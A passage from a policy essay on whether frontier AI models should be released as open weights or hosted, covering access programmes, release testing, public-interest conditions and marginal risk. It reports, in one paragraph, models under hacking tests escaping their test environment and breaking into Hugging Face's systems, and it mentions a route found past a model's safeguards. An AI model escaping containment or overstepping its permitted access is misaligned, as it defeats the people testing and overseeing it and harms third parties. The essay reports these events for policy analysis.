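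The stricter view follows from trusted access. If an ability is too dangerous for people who have not passed an identity check, it makes little sense to let another company post it online for everyone. But a national licence would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is already public, so such a rule needs international agreement to work well. Licences can also protect established companies from new competitors. The level of capability that requires a licence would have to rise over time, because forbidding publication protects nobody once similar models are easy to download.

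### Who counts as trusted

Hosting lets private companies decide who may use a model. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and more automated checks.

OpenAI has only partly kept this promise. Applicants can read which documents and devices they need, but OpenAI tells them that its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company complained that OpenAI had refused their application even though Persona's identity check succeeded and Anthropic's programme had accepted them instantly. One anonymous complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but OpenAI has admitted that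 it removed some people's access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Companies also decide when a model is safe enough for the public. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not built the safeguards needed to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. Those safeguards may well have been good enough, but the public had no say in the decision.

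A company can host a model without being the only judge of who gets access. An outside body could set the criteria for access and hear appeals while the company kept the weights. Shevlane acknowledged in 2022 that the institutions around structured access needed much more development.

### Small and foreign defenders

Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first members by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion.

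Defenders outside the United States face further obstacles. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported in June that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating access. When the American government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 later that month, a group of American organisations regained access first. Daybreak isn't available in every region either.

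Both companies have tried to widen access. Anthropic sells a tool that scans software with its public models, and is helping volunteer maintainers handle reports of flaws. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services around the world. Later that month it offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. These efforts reduce the problem, but the companies choose whom to help, and American policy can override their choices. A small firm in a country whose government has poor relations with the United States would do better with an open-weight model, even one several months behind.

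### Dependence and theft

A defender who relies on a hosted model also has to accept the provider's changes to its availability and terms. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, less than nine months after the model's preview began. In late October 2026, according to Johnson, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

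Customers can protect themselves by using several providers, or by keeping a downloaded model as a backup. This works well for routine tasks but less well for the most advanced ones, because few companies offer a model that can do them and each has its own approval process.

The last objection is that someone could steal the weights, a danger that Bengio and colleagues took seriously. A thief would escape all of the host's controls. Still, a state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, whereas publishing the model makes it available to every criminal group at once. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for stronger security than for publishing the weights.

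A thief could more easily steal the login of someone who has already passed the checks, and so get a model with fewer safeguards while looking like a trusted customer. To make this harder, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to have a physical security key, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. If a thief gets in anyway, OpenAI can close the account.

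## The case for letting test results decide what is released

Some people think a developer should measure how dangerous a model is before deciding how widely to release it, rather than start with a preference for open weights or hosting. They would let anyone download a model that can do little harm, but would keep strict controls on a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, whichever company made it.

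Hosted models need testing too. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its own models could hack, with their refusals reduced, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that keeping the weights closed did not prevent this. The firm adds that regulators generally care about foreseeable harm, so a rule about dangerous abilities is easier to justify legally than a rule about openness.

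### Anthropic's position

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter, Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they are useful to businesses, developers and researchers and cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

American officials were then considering whether to stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought a ban would address neither of the threats that worry him. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that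 a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

Amodei thinks open weights can carry a higher risk than hosted models, but he wants test results to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have to be tested before release for cyber risks, biological risks and the risk that a model acts against people's wishes (alignment risk). He also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to deter industrial-scale distillation.

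In June, Anthropic proposed a law that would require independent tests of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay a deployment that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Amodei would limit that power to four areas: biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems, and automated research and development. He also asked for protection against political favouritism.

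Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so a test that is harder for such models to pass would mostly hurt its competitors. But Z.AI, which makes part of its money from open-weight models, helped write a similar scheme.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues has eight contributors: five work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and three at Z.AI. It is voluntary and covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models.

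The risk management process has six stages. The developer first identifies how people could misuse the model or cause accidents with it, then sets thresholds for unacceptable risk. Next, it tests the model and evaluates the results, which place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The last two stages are reducing the risk, and deciding who is responsible for the release and what the developer must disclose.

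The thresholds are red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that the developer needs stronger safety measures. Both come from earlier work by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory used such lines to assess models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication.

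To judge whether a model has crossed a line, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it.
- **Enabling capability:** which dangerous tasks the model makes possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb.

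An open-weight model reaches this point at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer has to assess the most dangerous version that somebody else could make from it. The developer of a hosted model can assess the service as customers will use it, with its refusals, classifiers and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger, so testing only the version with safeguards is more misleading for the largest models.

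The release also reaches every kind of user at once, including people who rely on others to remove the safeguards. Developers can't reliably predict how long a safeguard will last once the weights are public, and a stricter threshold leaves room for that uncertainty.

### A hypothetical model

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at programming, and wants to publish the weights. It identifies cyberattacks as the main danger and prepares 100 simulated break-ins. It decides that 20 successes would cross the yellow line and 70 would cross the red line. (These numbers are invented, and a real assessment would use many kinds of test.)

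With its safeguards in place, the model completes 5 of the break-ins. The company then fine-tunes a copy to stop refusing, as an attacker would, and that copy completes 45.

| Dimension | If the company hosts the model | If it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The company's servers, with classifiers and records of use | Any suitable computer, possibly with no records |
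| Threat source | Account holders, whom the company can ban | Anyone, including people who download an altered copy |
| Enabling capability | 5 break-ins out of 100 | 45 break-ins out of 100 |
| Societal resilience | Many organisations take months to fix known flaws | The same, though defenders can also run the model themselves |
| Zone | Green | Yellow |

The company can therefore offer the model as a hosted service but should not publish the weights yet. Tse and colleagues recommend a restricted or staged release for models in the yellow zone. The company might give security firms six months of early access to find and fix flaws while it trains a new version on data with less material about attacks. It could publish the new version if an altered copy of that version completed only 15 break-ins. It might also publish the original if defenders had fixed enough flaws that success in the simulations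 had become weak evidence of success against real systems.

If the altered copy had completed 80 break-ins, the model would be in the red zone and the company would suspend the release. If the company discovered after publication that its tests had missed something, it could reclassify the model as red, but it could not recall the copies, so others would have to strengthen their defences.

The weak point in this procedure is judging societal resilience. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions without offering a formula, and they accept that organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model. A test score is hard to dispute, but a company whose competitor is about to release a model could easily persuade itself that defenders are ready.

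### Who must prove what

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, puts more of the burden on the developer. It proposes tiers of release in which a model becomes more open only as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models could remain fully open. More dangerous ones with clear scientific value could go to credentialed researchers, or into sandboxes where people can experiment without receiving the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer should not release the model.

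The think tank would also give developers less say over the thresholds. Tse and colleagues let a developer weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, whereas *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government-backed AI safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and test methods. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help the institutes, and institutes in different countries would coordinate their standards.

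Two releases in 2025 show why common testing standards might help. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required both companies to run the same tests.

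### Whether a mandatory test is a disguised ban

The blogger Xe Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argued that mandatory safety testing is "functionally a ban". Iaso expected it to confine progress to big companies' laboratories, and complained that Anthropic had not explained what the testing would involve. Anthropic's June proposal partly answers that complaint by specifying which risks and companies the law would cover. But Amodei did not say in his July statement what result would count as a pass.

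Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that Anthropic supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By August 2026, OpenAI had given its hosted model Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity risk. If open models are four to seven months behind, as the AI Security Institute estimated, one could reach that level between December 2026 and March 2027. If test results decided releases, a hosted model that strong might still pass because of its classifiers and account checks. An open-weight model with the same abilities would probably fail, because anyone could remove its safeguards. The rule would then stop every open-weight model at that level while letting hosted ones through.

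Open-weight models below the frontier can pass serious tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company ran its own tests and had four outside organisations look for problems, including dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions performed about as well on dangerous tasks as open-weight models that were already available, so Thinking Machines concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

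Developers may also find ways to make stronger models pass release tests. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, in which a developer puts selected abilities into separate parts of a model and can leave those parts out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that such methods have worked only at small scale. Thinking Machines hopes that filtering the training data will help in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge comes from particular laboratory protocols and results. Hacking is probably a harder case because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

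Another reply is that a model that fails a test could still be released later. Thinking Machines points out that a model can become less risky as defences improve. But a delay of several years would feel much like a ban to anyone who wanted to use the model while it was still among the best.

For now, the charge is wrong about most open-weight models, which are too weak to fail a sensible test. But the test would indeed ban publication of any future model that is dangerous once altered and that nobody knows how to make safe, and its supporters should say so openly. *Beyond the Binary* does, and acknowledges that most of the world might go without access to some models. Whether this is a fault depends on the danger. The test is meant to block a model that could help a novice start a pandemic, but it would be unreasonable to block one because its developer can't prove that it will never cause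 harm.

Alexander prefers to wait. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would waste political influence. He also expects AI to make attacks worse gradually, so that a small disaster will push governments to act before a large one. This is plausible for hacking, where attacks are common and people would notice if they got worse. It is less reassuring for biological weapons. Alexander admits that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack to warn governments. Governments that acted after the first attack would also be too late to recover the released weights.

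### What result would permit release

A developer can compare a new model with what people can already download, as Thinking Machines did, or hold it to a fixed limit on dangerous abilities. The comparison avoids blocking a model that would not add to the danger. But if developers may release any model that is not much more dangerous than existing ones, one careless developer lowers the standard for everyone else. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each one looks acceptable.

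A fixed limit prevents this drift but, like a licensing threshold, becomes pointless once similar models are easy to download. A workable rule probably needs both standards, the fixed limit to identify which models need close examination and the comparison to assess whether publishing them would increase the risk of misuse.

Thinking Machines supports testing but says it does not yet know what evidence should justify moving from one stage of release to the next, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or how to measure whether society is ready. It also has a commercial interest in one of the stages, because it sells Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models while the company keeps the weights.

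### Who sets the line

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American developers, disagree about how much power a tester should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the proposals they published eight days apart. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's plan would need does not yet exist, including defined thresholds and organisations to do the assessments. Mishcon de Reya thinks that thresholds based on a model's abilities are the right approach but that AI companies should not set them alone.

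David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, objects to any such agency. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that approval would involve long waits and that the United States would be handicapped against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison shows that inspection and competition can coexist, but restaurant inspectors have known standards to apply, whereas an agency testing frontier models would have to develop its standards while the models changed.

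Sacks's point about China is harder to answer. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China's government would need to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Z.AI helped write the framework, so at least one Chinese developer accepts that some models should stay unpublished. Other Chinese developers may not agree, and Z.AI itself might not hold back a model indefinitely if doing so seriously hurt its business.

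### How small developers would fare

Techdirt's Mike Masnick warns that compulsory testing can quickly become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. To avoid this, Amodei wants to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Anthropic's June proposal (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

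These limits exclude universities and most startups but would still cover companies far smaller than Anthropic, whose revenue, Kahn reports, was running at about $65 billion a year in August. A company earning less than a hundredth as much could face the same tests and would find them harder to afford. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the evaluation effort to the model, with only simplified evaluation for releases well below the frontier, which would help smaller companies whatever their revenue.

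Exempting small developers could also exempt dangerous models, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that publishes it. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense. But applying such a threshold requires testing, so even small developers would need at least a cheap screening test.

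The exemption would also cover many people who alter other companies' models. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small team could strip the safeguards from a large model without coming under the rule. The law would therefore have to require the original developer to test an altered copy before publishing the weights.

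## What a public-interest position on openness requires

The most vocal participants in the 2026 debate were mostly companies that sell models, chips or cloud services. Their proposals may still be good for everyone else, but somebody has to check whether they are. The public interest here means the interests of everyone a model affects, including people who never use it. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they never accepted any terms of use and could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer product.

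The public's interests overlap with those of developers, customers and governments but differ from all of them. A company that builds on cheap open weights keeps most of the savings and bears little of any harm to others. A government represents its own citizens and wants an advantage over rival states. The July letter that Microsoft and others signed has "American AI Leadership" in its title, but a clinic in Kenya could benefit from open weights whether or not America leads.

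Opinion polls help only a little. In a representative British survey published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). The institute's *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) argues that the British government and the European Union have instead been moving towards lighter rules. But the survey covered only one country and did not settle who should be able to download a model. The institute's *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) also says that nobody has a clear democratic vision of what technology in the public interest would mean.

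This vagueness lets almost anyone claim to act for the public. According to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, the institute found that British policymakers concentrate on principles and voluntary commitments and pay far less attention to whether these work. It was writing about public services, but the same problem affects model releases. A useful position needs conditions that an outsider can check:

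- People who can't build or pay for a model still benefit from it.
- Outsiders can examine the model.
- The developer assesses the risks to third parties and publishes the results.
- Whoever controls access states the rules, gives reasons for decisions and allows appeals.
- Someone answers for harm.
- No single company or state can cut off access that people depend on.

### Openwashing and concentrated power

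The word "open" can suggest that a model already meets these conditions. According to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), speakers at a February 2026 panel said that people use the word as a stand-in for democratisation, participation and sovereignty. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee any of these.

Openwashing means presenting something as open when it isn't. Michelle Thorne, an internet policy scholar, coined the term in 2009. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West applied it to AI in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that Llama 3 was better understood as closed because Meta offered little more than a download with restrictions on its use. The Open Source Initiative had similar complaints about Llama's licences, which limited some commercial uses and, in later versions, excluded people in the European Union.

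A company can have its lawyers read a model's licence before relying on the model. The public has less protection, because a government may give "open" models public money or lighter rules in the belief that outsiders can inspect and rebuild them. If outsiders can't, the public doesn't get the scrutiny that was meant to justify the money or the lighter rules.

Whittaker (2026), the president of the messaging service Signal, thinks even honest openness leaves most of the power with the largest companies. In *Open Source*, Whittaker accepts that it is useful to reuse a model, run it without sending data to a cloud company, and study its training data. But building a capable model still takes enormous amounts of data, labour and computing power, and the largest companies also control how products reach users. Stasenko (2026), the head of Pleias, a company that develops AI models, writes in *The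 Commons we have not (yet) created* that there is no open-source AI in the sense that there is open-source software. Of the capable open-weight models she names, only OLMo comes from a research institute.

These critics are right about who makes the models, but open weights move some power to users. Airbnb can keep using its customised Qwen model whatever Alibaba decides, but it has no say in the next version. Open weights therefore spread control over existing models much more widely than control over future ones. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI warns in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that if "open" just means downloadable, the world will have exchanged one set of closed laboratories for another.

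### Benefits for people who cannot build or pay

People who bear some of a technology's risks have a fair claim to some of its benefits. So far the benefits have been shared unevenly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but that the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Open weights can help people in poorer regions adapt a model to languages and local needs that a large company might ignore, as Tse and colleagues point out. But a village school can't run a model as large as Kimi K3 on an old laptop. A public-interest position therefore requires checking who actually uses a model, in which languages and at what price.

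Supporters of "public AI" want governments and other public bodies to fill this gap. Mozilla set out one version in 2024, calling for AI that provides public goods, serves public needs and is available for public use. Open Future, a European think tank, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, later wrote a report for policymakers on public AI. Participants in a policy seminar run by the nonprofit Aspiration, including two of Open Future's staff, discussed how to turn such principles into policy. Landay wants universities to build leading systems themselves, because they can work on timelines longer than a product cycle and pursue questions that will never earn revenue.

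Cost is a serious objection to a publicly funded frontier model, which would probably trail the best commercial ones. Taxpayers might get more from a bulk subscription to those. The objection is much weaker against a public computing centre that runs existing open-weight models for schools and clinics, because someone else has already paid to train them. A country could also buy access to a hosted model for difficult work and keep a public service for everyday use.

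### Examination by outsiders

People affected by a model shouldn't have to take its developer's word for what it does. Whittaker says some of Signal's users rely on it in life-or-death situations, and she doesn't want them to trust it because she is "a good talker". Security researchers regularly inspect Signal's code and report problems, which the organisation can then test and fix. Whittaker calls this kind of openness "the floor", meaning the minimum.

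Examining an AI model takes more than its weights. Landay notes that without the training data, nobody outside the company can study how that data shaped the model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different populations. Stanford HAI therefore asks for the highest class in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. A developer must release the weights, code and tools, along with the training data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. Researchers and communities must also have a practical way to study, change and contribute to the work.

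Full publication would also give attackers everything it gives examiners, and it could expose private information in the training data. These are good reasons not to require it for every model. But a developer can let independent examiners see a hosted model's weights and internal records without releasing them to everyone, and the law can protect researchers who look for dangerous flaws. A fair test of this access is whether the company grants it to competent critics it dislikes.

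Access also achieves little if nobody uses it. Tse and colleagues warn that the safety benefits of openness depend on outsiders having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. A small research model with a full set of published data may receive less scrutiny than a hosted model that several well-funded institutes have tested.

### Risks to people who never use the model

A customer who thinks a model is dangerous can refuse to buy it, but a bystander has no such choice. For example, the provider of a hosted model can add a hidden mark to each video it generates. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out or remove the mark, which makes fake videos harder to detect. The person shown in the fake video bears the harm.

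The developer should therefore assess harms to non-users before release and publish the results. Parker calls the general principle "safe before sale". For an open-weight model, the assessment must also cover altered versions. Non-users need the published results because they have no contract with the developer and no other way to find out what it knew.

Critics can reasonably answer that such assessments are often guesswork. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Faced with this problem in July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. That was sensible advice for the models of 2024. Today's models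 are far more capable, so collecting evidence and preparing to act have become more important.

A duty to publish an assessment is also much milder than a ban, and it produces some of the missing evidence. Developers can leave out details that would help an attacker, but an independent reviewer must see the full version so that a company can't hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

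### Fair rules for access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 without publishing its membership criteria. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small trade site, objected that outsiders couldn't judge whether the selection was fair, and that security teams left out had no published way to apply.

Anthropic has since become much clearer. From October, its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered three levels of access to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with published requirements for each.

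| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
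| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some small firms can meet the requirements. A testing company without a well-known accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent sample of its work. An individual researcher, however skilled, can't go beyond the first level.

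The arrangements for challenging a decision are weaker. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the second application. It can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a power company outside the US may need that government's approval and have no right to appeal its decision.

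Governments can treat companies just as badly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, but said that officials had offered only verbal evidence and that other public models could do the same things. It wanted any such power to be used through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in that standard, but it is a good one, and a security researcher whom Anthropic denies access could ask for the same.

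Some detailed reasons for rejecting an application, such as the signals that reveal a fake identity, would teach criminals how to write a better one. An independent reviewer could see these in confidence and tell the applicant only whether the decision was fair. Appeals need not slow down an emergency response, because a provider can block a suspicious account at once and hear the appeal afterwards.

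Companies can also argue that they are free to choose their customers. This argument is weaker when only two or three companies sell a capability that hospitals and banks need to defend themselves.

### Someone who answers for harm

If nobody has to compensate victims for harm caused by a model, the victims bear the loss, and developers have less reason to prevent further harm. The attacker should be held responsible first, but a victim may never learn who that was. Someone else must then be responsible for the harm they could reasonably have prevented, whether that is the original developer, the person who removed the safeguards or the company that hosted the altered version.

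This condition could hurt the most public-spirited developers. A university that publishes a model for free has no revenue to cover a large claim and no control over strangers who alter the model. If it were liable for everything they did with it, it would probably stop publishing. Limiting its liability to failures before release, such as skipping an obvious test, would avoid this but leave some victims with nobody to sue. A compensation fund paid for by the largest developers could help those victims, though careful companies would then be paying for harm that careless ones caused.

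### Access that nobody can cut off alone

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough to obey the June order, so it disabled both models for everyone. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, still had the older Mythos Preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Access depended on the export rule and had little to do with who needed the model.

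Fortune (2026) reports that two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which meant the government was now helping to choose the customers. Officials lifted the remaining controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to take steps to limit abuse of Fable's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Landay sees the episode as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes.

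But the power to cut people off is also the main safety advantage of hosting, and a government that discovers a serious flaw shouldn't have to wait for a committee before cutting off access. The condition is reasonable only if it is limited to essential access, meaning access whose loss would interrupt a service people depend on. A hospital needs some working system for finding intrusions, but not a guaranteed right to the most powerful model in the world.

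Several arrangements would meet this narrower condition. An organisation can use providers in different countries or keep a downloaded model in reserve, and governments can promise to notify each other before cutting off hospitals and utilities. Landay also wants people to be able to move their data and history between services, because customers can find it very hard to leave a company that holds years of their work. Under all of these arrangements, a provider could still ban a user who breaks the law.

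### Privacy against tracing

The conditions sometimes conflict. Records that help hold someone accountable for harm can also expose a journalist's sources or a company's unpublished flaws if someone steals the records or a court demands them.

Anthropic's identity checks show how tracing users can reduce their privacy and exclude some of them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people may need to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie. Persona, a contractor that OpenAI also uses, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. The company says it doesn't train models on them. It refuses digital and expired IDs, so a refugee with an out-of-date passport could fail the check despite doing nothing wrong.

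Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It is developing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's infrastructure. This would reduce the data's exposure, but the customer would still be under surveillance. Signal exposes much less because it keeps as much data as possible on the user's own device, where no provider can examine it.

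The sensible compromise is to ask for more identification as the possible harm increases. People should be able to translate a letter without showing a passport, but it is reasonable to ask for one before helping someone attack a power grid, even in an authorised test. The difficult cases are in between, and anyone taking a position on them has to accept that strong privacy will let some offenders escape.

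### Three models

Signal uses a small open-source model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them before posting. OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the models' weights, training data and code. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a frontier model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The conditions apply very differently to these three cases.

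| Condition | Signal's face detector | OLMo | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits reach people who can't build or pay | Yes, in a free app | Partly, since someone must pay to run it | Indirectly, through safer software |
| Outsiders can examine it | Yes | Yes, including the training data | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Risks to third parties | Low, so a short assessment is enough | Need a new assessment as the models improve | High, so a full outside assessment is needed |
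| Fair access rules | Nobody controls access | Nobody controls access | Published, but without independent appeals |
| Someone answers for harm | Signal, for its own app | Unclear after others alter it | Anthropic can identify users, but its own duties are unsettled |
| Nobody can cut off access | Yes | Yes, for existing copies | No |

The face detector passes easily, and it also protects bystanders who have never used Signal. It runs entirely on the phone, so the conflict between privacy and tracing barely arises. Most modest open-weight models deserve similar treatment. Requiring identity checks or an expensive audit for them would take away benefits while preventing very little harm.

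OLMo is the most open to outside examination, but its openness is acceptable only because its abilities are modest. If a future version could help a novice make a biological weapon, the published data and code would make it easier to rebuild and alter, and it would be no safer for coming from a nonprofit. The public interest would then favour giving researchers supervised access, along with more funding for fully open models that lack this ability, since these let outsiders study how training shapes a model.

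Mythos is the hardest case. Restricting it is justified as long as its hacking and biological abilities put other people at risk, but the public benefits from it more than the restriction suggests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it still shares its underlying model with the public Fable, and on one test of scientific research Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Mythos now costs $8 per million input tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview, but the lower price doesn't help defenders who can't get approval to use it.

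To meet the conditions, Anthropic would need to publish how many applicants it rejects, by country and size, and let an independent body hear appeals. It would also need to give critics a way to examine the model without depending on the company's goodwill. No company can meet the last condition alone, because the US government could issue another order like the one in June. As long as that is true, foreign hospitals and utilities will need a reliable alternative.

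## How much an open release adds to existing risk

Someone who wants to write a scam email can already use a search engine, a hosted chatbot or an older open-weight model. Publishing one more model increases risk only if it lets people do harm that would otherwise be harder or impossible. Researchers call this increase marginal risk, and much of the dispute over open weights is about how large it is.

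Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the risk added by an open release as the increase in risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with hosted models or older technology such as web search. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. But their method doesn't assume the added risk is small, and they found it was large in one of their two worked examples.

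### Six steps and two examples

The method has six steps, which the table applies to two kinds of misuse as they stood in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools for this | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
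| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Takedowns by social media platforms |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Several real cases with victims, since fine-tuned models made the images easy for non-experts to produce |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
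| Assumptions | Defenders keep getting good tools and use them | People will go on misusing old models even if new ones are safer |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but they hadn't shown that open models increased the existing risk.

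The conclusion about software flaws is out of date. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox browser releases into working exploits before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. This is much stronger evidence of added risk than anything available in 2024, though it isn't evidence of a crime, because researchers ran the model.

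Even a complete assessment does not settle whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method can't be used to weigh the risk against the benefits or to assess threats nobody has thought of.

### Marginal risk as a formula

Kapoor and colleagues don't write their idea as a formula, but a simple version is:

ΔR = Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) × hᵢ

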